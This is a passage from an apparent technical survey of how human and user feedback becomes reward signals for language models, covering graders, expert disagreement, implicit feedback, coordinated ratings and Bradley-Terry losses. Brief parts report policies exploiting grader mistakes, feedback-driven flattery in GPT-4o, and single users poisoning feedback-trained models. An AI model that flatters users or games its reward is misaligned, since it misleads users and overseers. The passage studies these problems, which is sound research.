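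The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. Some asked for several things, and the grader accepted just one of them. For others, the grader gave credit for a point that the answer only implied. For the rest, it accepted an answer that was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. Splitting compound criteria helps with the first problem, but Mehta and colleagues warn against splitting too far. If the bicarbonate rubric gave separate points for naming the formula, inserting the weight and multiplying correctly, the answer with the overdose would earn most of them.

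Even a perfect grader would miss whatever the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the better grader to the model it started from. When the three stronger models graded with the rubrics, as is usual, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for things an answer should contain, and only 9% was for things it should avoid, such as errors.

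Those rubrics came from an automatically generated collection. HealthBench's physicians put more weight, about 22%, on what to avoid, but they too mostly listed things to include. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead someone. No physicians compared the answers in this study, so the evidence for the drop in quality comes from other language models.

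### Checking the automatic grader

Since an automated grader can score thousands of answers, correcting its mistakes is an efficient use of expert time. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) collected 9,217 physician scores and tested whether language models would give the same scores. On a set of difficult diagnostic cases, two physicians agreed 67% of the time. All the models had the same rubric, but Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the physicians 68% of the time, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them only about 30% of the time. No model was consistently strict or lenient. Claude, for example, gave the lowest scores on one set of cases and the highest on another.

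The researchers then trained a smaller open model on physicians' scores, using between 2 and 46 cases per task. On the difficult diagnostic cases, training on 93 scored answers to just two cases raised the model's agreement with physicians from 46% to 61%. Putting scored examples into the model's prompt worked less reliably, and on one task it lowered agreement from 76% to 67%. The trained grader could then score thousands of answers on a hospital's own computers, but Buckley and colleagues used it only to evaluate models. If it were used to train a policy, the policy would produce answers unlike those the physicians had scored and would be rewarded when the grader mistakenly scored them too highly, so experts would have to keep checking the grader.

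An average agreement figure can also hide a weakness in one area. *AI Consilium* recommends checking a grader against physicians separately for each criterion, and cites a comparison of five model graders in which even the best grader matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. Adding more graders may not solve this, because a majority vote doesn't correct a bias that all the graders share. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four model graders were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians when judging whether answers expressed enough uncertainty.

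### When experts disagree

The two clinicians in that study agreed on only 74% of the answers, so the grader's target depends on which clinician the developer asks. In OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations, clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer about mental health, suicide or emotional reliance was desirable.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. This is weaker agreement than it sounds, because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people who did so at random would disagree in only about 35% of cases.

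Raw agreement rates are hard to compare between studies because raters sometimes agree by chance. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two physicians checked labels that a model had given to health questions, and their ratings matched 83% to 87% of the time. But kappa, which corrects for chance, was only between 0 and 0.18, because they approved nearly all the labels. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians had a similar raw agreement of 84.1% on whether answers were correct, but a much higher kappa of 0.61. They agreed far less on how difficult the questions were.

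Some disagreement arises because the same expert judges the same case differently at different times. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Developers can detect this inconsistency by showing experts the same answer twice, but none of HealthBench's physicians saw a case twice.

Disagreement can also come from a poorly specified question. HealthBench's physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. When the conversation was clear but the medicine was uncertain, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases, presumably because they could agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty. Giving experts more context should therefore help, but this effect explains only about 3% of the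 variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained. Differences in how strict physicians were overall explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts.

Psychiatrists in another study differed in a more consistent way. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 model answers on eight factors, using the same instructions and rubric. Their reliability, measured by intraclass correlation, was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and their average scores on the five-point scales differed by as much as 1.69 points. In interviews, they attributed their ratings to different approaches to care, which stressed safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context.

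A psychiatrist who puts safety first might give a 5 to an answer that immediately tells a suicidal user to call a crisis line, while one who worries that the user will then stop talking might give it a 2. The average of 3.5 describes neither view, and a model trained on such averages may learn to give answers that both psychiatrists dislike. The study included only three psychiatrists, too few to establish how common each approach is, but it shows that a shared rubric may not remove the differences.

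To test whether experts really hold different views, a developer can give them the same information and let them discuss the case. Discussion settled most disagreements in OpenAI's early work on summaries, which suggests that those were oversights. If two psychiatrists still disagree after discussion, more ratings will only measure how many people hold each view, and the developer has to choose a standard. OpenAI did so by writing detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour and asking outside clinicians to review them. For evaluation, Buckley and colleagues suggest training a separate grader on the scores of each group, such as specialists and generalists, and checking whether the verdict on a model changes.

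## Collecting and interpreting feedback from users

A parent who asks a chatbot to explain the moon landing to a child soon sees whether the child understood, but most parents don't tell the developer. The developer has to guess from what the product recorded, such as a click, a copied paragraph or another question.

### What a product can record

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Many more leave a record of what they did with an answer. At Meta, Nie and colleagues trained models to predict five reactions to a message from an AI character: a reply within ten minutes, a "love" emoji, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and a written comment on the answer.

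Users also give feedback in the conversation itself. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of messages, users asked again and stated or implied what should change. Another 4.8% repeated the request without adding anything, and 1.25% praised the answer.

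| Signal | Coverage | Delay | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | About 1–3% of users | Seconds, or not until the end of the conversation | A friendly goodbye; anger at a justified refusal |
| Emoji | Messaging products, and only users who like to react | Seconds to minutes | A joke, or politeness towards a character |
| Choice between two answers | Only prompts for which the product shows two | As long as it takes to read both | Length, position on the screen, or a random click to get on with the task |
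| Copying | Frequent for facts and code, rare in casual chat | Seconds to minutes | Copying a doubtful answer in order to check it |
| Regenerating | Only users who want another attempt | Seconds | Curiosity, or a wish for several options |
| Continuing | Every answer, since the user either replies or stops | Up to ten minutes by Meta's definition | Confusion or a missing detail |
| Accepted edits | Every suggestion in a coding or writing tool | Immediate for the click, longer for the final version | Accepting now and repairing later; a change of plan |
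| Written correction | About a quarter of messages in WildChat | The next message | An unclear first request, a personal taste, or a mistake by the user |

The feedback signals that cover the most users, such as whether someone continues a conversation, are often the hardest to interpret. Suppose a parent asks a model to explain a space mission to a child. The parent may continue because the child loved the explanation, or because it left out how the astronauts got home. Stopping is just as ambiguous, since the parent may have received a complete answer or given up on a poor one.

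Edits carry more information, because they show what the user wanted instead. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used edits to train a code-completion tool at Tencent. When the tool suggests code, the system records the lines before and after the cursor, then tracks what the programmer writes between them until the programmer moves to another file or changes those lines. A language model trims the result to what the programmer needed at the moment of the suggestion, and the tool learns to produce that straight away. Programmers accepted 25.7% of suggestions before this training and 35.7% after it. Some of the gain may come from the trimming, which aims for suggestions that a person can check in seconds, because short suggestions are easier to accept even if they save less work.

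Chang and colleagues studied feedback that users can give without pressing a button. With the consent of 59 paid workers, they tracked the workers' mouse activity and used webcams to estimate where they looked as they read answers. A reward model given only the text picked the answer the workers preferred about 55% of the time, and a model also given the mouse and gaze data did so 64% of the time. The mouse data helped more than the gaze data, partly because readers have to scroll through long answers. The 64% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features from all their data, including the test examples. The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each task, and ordinary users may read much less carefully.

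### Permission, storage and sampling

A thumbs-up is useless for training unless the developer also has the prompt, the earlier turns, the rated answer and a record of which model version wrote it. In practice, users who let a developer train on their ratings are therefore also letting it keep their conversations.

Developers and researchers have obtained that permission in different ways. For InstructGPT, OpenAI relied on its recurring notice to customers. WildChat offered free access to GPT models in exchange for the chat logs. Chang and colleagues asked for consent to record mouse movements and the webcam, and they note that mouse movements are already easy to collect at scale. Someone who agreed to have their chats stored may not expect the product to also record where they rest the mouse.

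Old conversations stay useful, which gives developers a reason to keep them. Meta trained each new reward model on all the comparisons it had collected so far, many of them based on users' chats. If a user deletes a conversation, the developer can leave it out of later training runs, but the deletion doesn't change a model already trained on it. Personalisation requires even more storage. Jin and colleagues summarised each person's preferences from a history of conversations, so they had to know which chats came from the same person. They list privacy-preserving personalisation as future work.

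Meta uses fixed rules and trained models to look for and remove identifying details from conversations before raters or training programs receive them. Rules work well for phone numbers and email addresses, but less well for a message about "the only dentist in our village", which identifies someone without naming them.

When Meta samples from the filtered logs, it also matches the mix of languages, regions, purposes and conversation lengths to either real traffic or a chosen target. To find difficult prompts, Nie and colleagues now prefer those for which several sampled answers get widely different reward scores. They previously picked the prompts with the lowest average scores, but this gave them four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, because their reward model gave lower scores to long conversations in general.

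A sample made up only of rated conversations would have a more basic flaw, because it would leave out nearly everyone.

### Why silence is not disapproval

One tempting way to include the silent users is to count every answer without a reaction as a failure. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, show what is wrong with this. They treat a recorded signal, such as a copy, as the product of two things that the log does not show separately:

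$$Y = Y^* \cdot T.$$

Here $Y^*$ is 1 if the user likes the answer and 0 otherwise, and $T$ is 1 if the user is disposed to act and 0 otherwise. The logged value $Y$ is 1 only when the user both likes the answer and acts. A zero can come from someone who liked the answer but was not disposed to act, or from someone who disliked it, even if they would have copied a good one.

In an invented example, two new answers to the moon prompt have 10,000 readers each. Answer A is a fact sheet, which some parents copy into a school handout. Answer B is a story, which parents mostly read aloud.

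| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who like it | 5,000 (50%) | 7,000 (70%) |
| Share of those readers who react | 4% | 1% |
| Recorded reactions | 200 (2.0%) | 70 (0.7%) |
| Readers who like it but stay silent | 4,800 | 6,930 |
| Recorded share divided by reaction rate | 2.0 / 4 = 50% | 0.7 / 1 = 70% |

Raw counts make A look almost three times as popular as B, although more people like B. A reward model trained on these counts would favour fact sheets. Dividing each count by its reaction rate correctly ranks B above A.

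The reaction rate is hard to determine. Answer B would get its 0.7% if 70% of readers liked it and 1% of those reacted, but also if 7% liked it and 10% of those reacted. The developer needs other information to tell which is true, and could get it by asking a random sample of readers whether they liked the answer, then checking how many of the satisfied ones had reacted. To use that rate more widely, the developer has to assume that people who answered the survey resemble those who did not, and that readers of similar answers react about as often.

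The correction is also sensitive to small errors. If the developer estimates B's reaction rate at 1.5% instead of 1%, the corrected figure falls to 47%, which puts A ahead again. Chance can also distort the result when there are few readers. With 1,000 readers, B would get about seven reactions, and a typical random variation of two or three reactions would move the corrected figure by about 26 percentage points.

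Wang and colleagues try to manage without a survey. They train one model to predict whether a user likes an answer and another to predict whether the user acts, both from the text of the prompt and the answer. Let $p$ be the predicted probability of liking and $t$ that of acting. The probability that a silent reader liked the answer is then

$$P(Y^* = 1 \mid Y = 0) = \frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}.$$

For answer B this is $0.7 \times 0.99 / 0.993$, or about 70%. In training, each silent reader of B counts as 70% of a favourable example and 30% of an unfavourable one. The method alternates between calculating these shares and improving the two models.

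The formula assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, users who like the answer are as likely to act as users who dislike it. Even then, a developer cannot tell from the log what share of users like the answer, because 50% liking it with 4% acting produces the same 2.0% as 4% liking it with 50% acting. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if its estimated shares are correct, but a developer cannot verify those shares from clicks.

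They tested the method on three public datasets with known labels, hiding most of the information to imitate silent users. On UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers, a reward model that treated silence as disapproval explained 15% of the variation in the true labels, while the corrected one explained 52%. On HelpSteer, a forerunner of NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, the figures were 12% and 31%. The advantage shrank as more of the simulated users reacted. But every liked answer had the same chance of getting a reaction, so the test did not include a pair like A and B, where the rates differ. The test shows that counting silence as disapproval harms the reward model, but not whether the method can recover real users' reaction rates.

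### Four biases in Meta's user signals

Even if we could correct perfectly for users who give no feedback, it would still be unclear what a reaction refers to. Nie and colleagues found that their predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up agreed fairly well with a reward model trained on raters' comparisons. But they concluded that four biases made models of user signals unsuitable as a direct reward.

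Users often give feedback late. When an assistant asks a clarifying question, most people just answer it and save the thumbs-up for the final reply. A model trained on these ratings learns to give long, concrete answers instead of asking clarifying questions. With the moon prompt, it would learn not to ask what the child already knows about rockets, even when asking leads to a better explanation.

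Users also tend to click thumbs-up at the end of conversations, where characters often say things like "thank you" or "have a good night". They may be rating the whole conversation, but the rating is recorded as feedback on the farewell. Nie and colleagues connect this with the flattery that OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o.

The third bias comes from differences between uses. Romantic role-play and image generation, for example, have very different ratios of positive to negative reactions. Suppose 90% of role-play ratings and 60% of image ratings are positive. A model could then predict many ratings correctly from the type of conversation alone. It would help little in choosing between two replies in the same role-play, and it might reward a policy for steering other conversations towards romance.

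Finally, satisfaction carries over from earlier turns. A user who has enjoyed ten messages may well like the eleventh, so a model can predict the user's satisfaction accurately from their earlier mood, without evaluating the latest answer.

Meta therefore gave these signals a smaller role. It uses rejection sampling: for each prompt, it samples several answers, scores them and keeps the best one as an example for supervised fine-tuning. The scores include predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but they depend mainly on raters' preferences. A user-signal model can thus influence which of a few answers the policy imitates, while the policy has much less opportunity to search for answers that exploit the signal's biases.

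### Whether written feedback helps

Written feedback avoids some of these problems because users usually say what they are commenting on. A parent who writes "she doesn't know what an orbit is" identifies the fault and suggests how to fix it. Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from such messages.

Studies also disagree about how common feedback messages are. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages sampled from WildChat. About 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. By Jin and colleagues' figures for the same collection, about 36% of messages were renewed attempts with feedback, once opening messages are excluded. That is twice the share that expressed an opinion in *WILDREWARD*. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions, since Jin and colleagues also count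 messages that merely refine the request.

Feedback is concentrated in long conversations. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every message after the first in 34 WildChat conversations. From the fifth turn on, 85 of 86 messages contained feedback. Many satisfied users had presumably left by then, so a dataset of written feedback over-represents requests that went badly. It may also miss much of the feedback users gave. When the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in their fully labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

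Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of users' complaints helps in training. They collected answers that users had criticised and had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each, one when given only the original request and the other when also given the criticised answer and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 replacements of one kind or the other.

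On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, using the complaints improved scores in three of four comparisons and made no difference in the fourth. Vicuna, for example, scored 6.86 out of 10 with complaints from WildChat and 6.38 without them. On WildBench, a set of longer and harder requests from real users, using the complaints lowered scores in all four comparisons. Vicuna's score fell from 28.0 to 23.4, below the 26.0 it had before any of this training. Training on answers to randomly chosen requests, whether or not anyone had complained, worked best on WildBench.

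One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench requests are already clear, and training a model to guess unspoken wishes makes it follow clear instructions less closely. The way they built the training data makes this plausible. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the model is trained to answer the original request with a vegan recipe, even though that request didn't ask for one.

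Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) use this example in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* to separate personal preferences from faults that matter to everyone. A language model judged that only 48% of the complaints they extracted should apply to all future users with the same question. They kept only those complaints, and argue that such feedback is very useful but that automatic judges fail to notice the improvement it brings.

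In their first experiment, they took good answers to 500 difficult requests and had a language model insert one of four kinds of error into each. One error removed the condition from a database command, so that it would delete every user's account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then revised the answers, with or without a feedback message explaining how to fix the error. The large model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without. The small one, Qwen3-8B, fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without.

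Telling the models only that something was wrong helped much less. In a smaller test, it raised the large model's success by about 3 percentage points and the small model's by 10. A thumbs-down carries about as much information as this kind of feedback, which suggests that developers lose most of a complaint's value when they reduce it to a negative mark.

The second experiment used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The large model resolved 89% of the issues with feedback and 70% without, and the small model resolved 53% and 26%. For the cases where only the revision made with feedback resolved the issue, Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. It chose the revision that resolved the issue in only 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. In the rest, it called a tie or preferred the revision that didn't resolve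 the issue. Revisions made without feedback changed the style more often, and Gemini seemed to favor that.

The evidence from real conversations is weaker than these figures suggest, because another language model decided whether each revision had resolved the issue. Its agreement with a human check was low, with a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the artificial errors. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes on real data may therefore be that other model's mistakes about which answers were fixed. In the more reliable experiment, with artificial errors, the judge still picked the large model's corrected answer only 54.6% of the time, so the blind spot is probably real, though it may be smaller than the 34% implies.

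This helps explain why Liu and colleagues' reward model tended to score answers higher when they were written without the complaint. It doesn't settle the dispute about training, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues only tested whether a model could repair an answer after reading a complaint about it. They did not train any model on the repaired answers, although they expect their findings to carry over. GPT-4, which scored the trained models in the earlier study, may share the blind spot, but its scores did show gains on MT-Bench.

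### Training on users' messages

Two other projects heavily filtered users' messages, trained models on them, and report clear gains. Peng and colleagues used WildChat to build a reward model called WildReward. A language model sorted users' follow-up messages into five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. The researchers dropped most of the neutral messages and kept about 186,000 examples, each with a quality score from 1 to 4. The reward model learned to predict this score, so raters did not need to compare responses.

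WildReward also had to correct feedback from users who complained when the model rightly refused a harmful request. It corrected 572 such examples, about 0.3% of the data. In test cases where refusing was right, the smaller of the two WildReward models preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time with the correction and 28.5% without it. But on harmless requests, where the model should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal, the correction reduced accuracy from 97.0% to 72.0%.

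Praise can mislead in the same way. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused. A developer who simply rewards praised answers would make such compliance more common.

On standard tests of reward models, WildReward did about as well as models trained on comparisons. The larger version, with 8 billion weights, was best on a test in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. On RewardBench, an older test, it scored 86.0%, while the best of the others reached 95.1%. Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Llama wrote eight answers to each prompt, WildReward scored them, and Llama learned to prefer the best to the worst. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when trained with ArmoRM, a conventional reward model. When the researchers instead used answers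 sampled before training began, the average reached only 58.6.

Jin and colleagues trained the same Llama model more directly on what users wrote, an approach they call reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). In one version, a model rewrites an unsatisfactory answer according to the user's complaint, and the policy learns to prefer the rewrite to the original. In the other, a reward model scores new answers using a summary of the user's preferences, taken from their earlier conversations. This second version can also use requests that received no feedback.

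OpenAI's o3 compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones in held-out conversations. The untrained Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons, and the version trained on rewrites won 52.0%. A third version, trained on rewrites the model made without seeing the user's feedback, won 46.3%, so the content of the feedback accounts for only about 6 of the 20 points gained. In a human study, ten people preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained one in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons. That study did not include the version without feedback, so it did not measure what the feedback itself added.

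Here too, most of the gain came from filtering. Jin and colleagues used an existing reward model to discard rewrites that scored worse than the original, and applied further quality checks. The version trained on rewrites gained 23.4 points in the user-based test with these filters, but only 2.5 without them. RLHI therefore still depends on a measure of quality from outside the conversations. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept only the users' messages from the old conversations and had Llama generate new answers. The users' complaints therefore refer to answers that Llama did not write, although it had the surrounding conversation as context when it generated the new ones.

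A separate experiment on mathematics used feedback from simulated users, which pointed to a wrong step but did not correct it, as in "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". The experiment raised Llama's average on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated feedback relied on an existing dataset in which people had carefully marked wrong steps, so it was probably more accurate than real users' complaints would be.

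Both projects found that feedback from a wider variety of users improved training. Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 people with a few conversations each than from ten people who supplied about the same amount of data. Peng and colleagues also improved their reward model by drawing the same number of examples from ten times as many users. A developer that limits how much any one person contributes may therefore get a better model as well as some protection against abuse.

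### Dishonest and coordinated feedback

Anyone with an account can rate answers, including people who want to change what the model tells others. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user's votes can lastingly change a model trained on feedback, even its factual claims and the security of the code it writes. Such votes are hard to detect because they look like normal use of the product.

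A simple defence is to limit each account's influence. A cap on ratings per account would stop one busy account from dominating a rare topic. OpenAI used a similar cap for InstructGPT, of 200 prompts per user, but its purpose was to keep the prompts varied. A developer can also ignore ratings from new accounts until they have a history of ordinary use. Community Notes, the system on X in which users rate notes that add context to posts, offers some evidence on such measures. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) proposes a rule for publishing these notes that caps each account's weight and gives new accounts no influence.

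Caps are less effective against a coordinated group. In the same work's simulations of the existing Community Notes algorithm, up to five coordinated new accounts could change the outcome for only 2.1% of pending notes, but up to twenty could do so for 69.5%. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) examines counting only the ratings of a random sample of accounts as a defence against groups. Attackers do not know which accounts will be sampled, so a 1% sample would force them to maintain a hundred times as many.

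For a chatbot, that protection would discard most of the feedback. If 2% of a million users rate answers, a 1% sample leaves 200 of those 20,000, perhaps none of whom speak a less common language or ask about a specialised subject. A developer could sample less strictly and have raters or experts check any sudden agreement among users before training on it. That check is also needed to protect honest users, because a class of students who all report the same wrong answer can look like a coordinated attack.

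## Turning judgements into a reward

When a rater compares two answers about the moon landing, their click records only which one they preferred. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, and for thousands of new answers that nobody has read.

### From a choice to a score

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden strength, a positive number, and assumes that an answer wins a comparison with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A wins 75% of the time. Writing each strength as $e^r$ lets the score $r$ be any number, positive or negative:

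$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{r_A}$ gives the second. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

In the reward model, a small extra layer outputs the score after the end of the answer. Training looks for the weights that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. As Lambert derives, this is the same as minimising the loss

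$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Suppose the model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts a probability of about 0.69 that a rater will choose A. The loss depends on which response the rater chose.

| | Rater chose A | Rater chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave this choice | 0.69 | 0.31 |
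| Loss | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| Push on A's score | up, 0.31 | down, 0.69 |
| Push on B's score | down, 0.31 | up, 0.69 |

The push is the slope of the loss, which equals 1 minus the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. A likely choice changes the scores little, while an unlikely one pushes them more than twice as hard, even if the rater made it by mistake. The push changes the model's weights, so the scores of similar answers to other prompts change too.

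This loss does not depend on how strongly the rater preferred A. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference, so that the model had to give clearly unequal answers scores that were further apart. With a margin of 1, the loss in the first column would rise from 0.37 to 0.80. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it saw diminishing improvements after scaling.

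The formula also makes assumptions that people don't always meet. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it has no place for ties, assumes that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and gives an answer the same score whatever the alternative was. Meta avoids some of these limits with a second kind of model, which reads both answers together and predicts the winner. Nie and colleagues use the ordinary model's scores in reinforcement learning, but use both kinds of model to compare new versions of their chat model, so a version that exploits one model's mistakes is less likely to look good.

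### Why scores are hard to compare across prompts

If the model scored the two moon answers 101.2 and 100.4, the difference would still be 0.8 and the loss would still be 0.37. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every answer's score for one prompt leaves all the comparison probabilities unchanged. The constant can differ between prompts, so a moon answer scored 1.2 may be better than a volcano answer scored 3, and the loss would not correct the model.

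This matters when a developer ranks answers to different prompts together or applies one cut-off to all of them, but not when it picks the best of several answers to one prompt. Meta uses such a cut-off in rejection sampling, where it keeps the best answer to a prompt only if its score passes a fixed threshold. The same weakness explains why Meta's search for difficult prompts turned up too many long role-play conversations.

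Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured the effect on data selection. They trained small reward models on human ratings from 0 to 4, with four answers to each prompt. Some models learned both each prompt's average rating and the differences between its answers, while others learned only the differences. In the larger of two sizes, the models trained only on differences ranked 76.1% of pairs of answers to the same prompt correctly, against 75.3% for the others. But when the researchers kept the top 30% of answers across all test prompts, the models trained only on differences selected answers that people had rated 0.12 points lower than those the other models selected.

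The loss leaves each prompt's constant free, but that constant is not necessarily random. In a second experiment, the researchers took six existing reward models and subtracted from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt. This lowered the human ratings of the selected answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, although it should have raised them if the constants were pure noise. Without the subtraction, the models selected answers with an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. One network scores every prompt, so a fault such as an invented fact probably lowers the score wherever it occurs. Developers can therefore compare raw scores across prompts, but they should first check the scores against some human ratings.

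Another solution is to have raters compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows this and shows that, under simple assumptions, such pairs differ more in quality than answers to the same prompt, which makes them easier to label correctly. However, raters would have to compare the quality of unrelated answers, such as an explanation of the moon landing and a pasta recipe.

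### Classifiers for single verdicts

A thumbs-up has no rejected answer to go with it. For such signals, Nie and colleagues train a classifier, which predicts the probability that a user will react to a given answer. If $u$ is the model's raw output and $s$ is 1 when the reaction occurred and 0 when it did not, the loss is

$$L = -\left[\, s \log \sigma(u) + (1 - s) \log(1 - \sigma(u)) \,\right].$$

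Here, adding a constant to every score does change the loss. At $u = 1.2$, the model predicts a reaction with a probability of 0.77. Raising every score by 4 would increase that probability to 0.99, and each user who didn't react would then add 5.2 to the loss instead of 1.5. The data therefore determine the level of the scores, and each score on its own corresponds to a predicted share of users who would react.

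A classifier can help forecast how users will react to a chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one at Meta to predict "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to an answer. They averaged its predictions over a fixed set of 10,000 prompts for each of ten versions of a chatbot. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions when real users tried the versions. But a classifier's training data reflects everything that affects the reaction, including the topic and the user's mood, whereas comparing two answers to the same prompt holds the prompt constant. The classifier also learns from missing reactions as negative examples unless the developer corrects for this.

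### What upsampling does to the probabilities

Users gave a Love reaction to only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Han and colleagues trained their classifier on a million examples and raised the share with the reaction to 10%, a technique called upsampling. Without it, they would have needed about 100 million messages to include 100,000 Love reactions.

A classifier trained on such data learns that reactions are common. In the real traffic, there is one reaction for every 999 messages without one. In the training data, there is one for every 9. The odds are 111 times too high, and so are the odds in the model's predictions. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) give the standard correction. If $\tau$ is the true share of positives and $\bar{y}$ is their share in the training data, the developer subtracts

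$$\ln\left[\frac{1-\tau}{\tau} \cdot \frac{\bar{y}}{1-\bar{y}}\right] = \ln(999 \times 0.111) \approx 4.7$$

from the raw output $u$. A prediction of 10% then becomes 0.1%, 50% becomes 0.9%, and 90% becomes 7.5%. The order of the answers stays the same, since every output moves by the same amount. The distances between the probabilities do not: 50% and 90% are 40 points apart before the correction and less than 7 points apart after it. Anyone who adds such a probability to other rewards has to know which version they are using.

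*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) provides a test of the theory, using models that predict whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. About 19% of the tumours in the training data were malignant. According to the formula, balancing the data to half and half should make the predicted odds about 4.2 times too high. They were 3.7 to 4.5 times too high, depending on the method, and the models got no better at ranking patients by risk. Upsampling is therefore mainly a way to save data and computation.

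King and Zeng's correction works only if the developer samples at random within the positives and within the negatives. They give the example of comparing liver cancer patients from one hospital with healthy people from the whole country, where the two groups also differ in how readily they see a doctor. A developer who took the extra Love reactions mostly from companionship chats would make a similar mistake. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that the correction also fails for synthetic positives, because they change what a positive looks like as well as how common it is. Liu recommends adjusting the predictions on held-out data with the true share of positives.

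### Wrong labels

Some of the judgements behind any reward model are mistakes. If chance reverses a quarter of the labels in a test set, even a model that always picks the truly better answer agrees with only 75% of them. More generally, if a model is right with probability $a$ and a share $f$ of the labels are reversed, its measured accuracy is

$$a(1 - f) + (1 - a)f.$$

With $f = 0.25$, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 70%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 65%. Noise halves the gap between them, so a real improvement can be easy to miss.

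Randomly reversed labels shrink the differences between scores, even when the ranking stays the same. Suppose everyone would prefer A to B, but a quarter of the labels are reversed. The best fit to those labels gives A a 75% chance of winning, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.1. A still ranks first, but the scores are closer together than they would be with correct labels. Wu (2026) found this effect in *Aligning to Illusions* by randomly reversing labels in Anthropic's comparisons. Reversing 10% of them lowered a small reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Reversing about 16% halved its average score difference, while a model with two billion weights needed about 33% for the same drop. With half the labels reversed, they no longer held any information about which answer people preferred, and the small model's scores followed answer length more closely than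 before.

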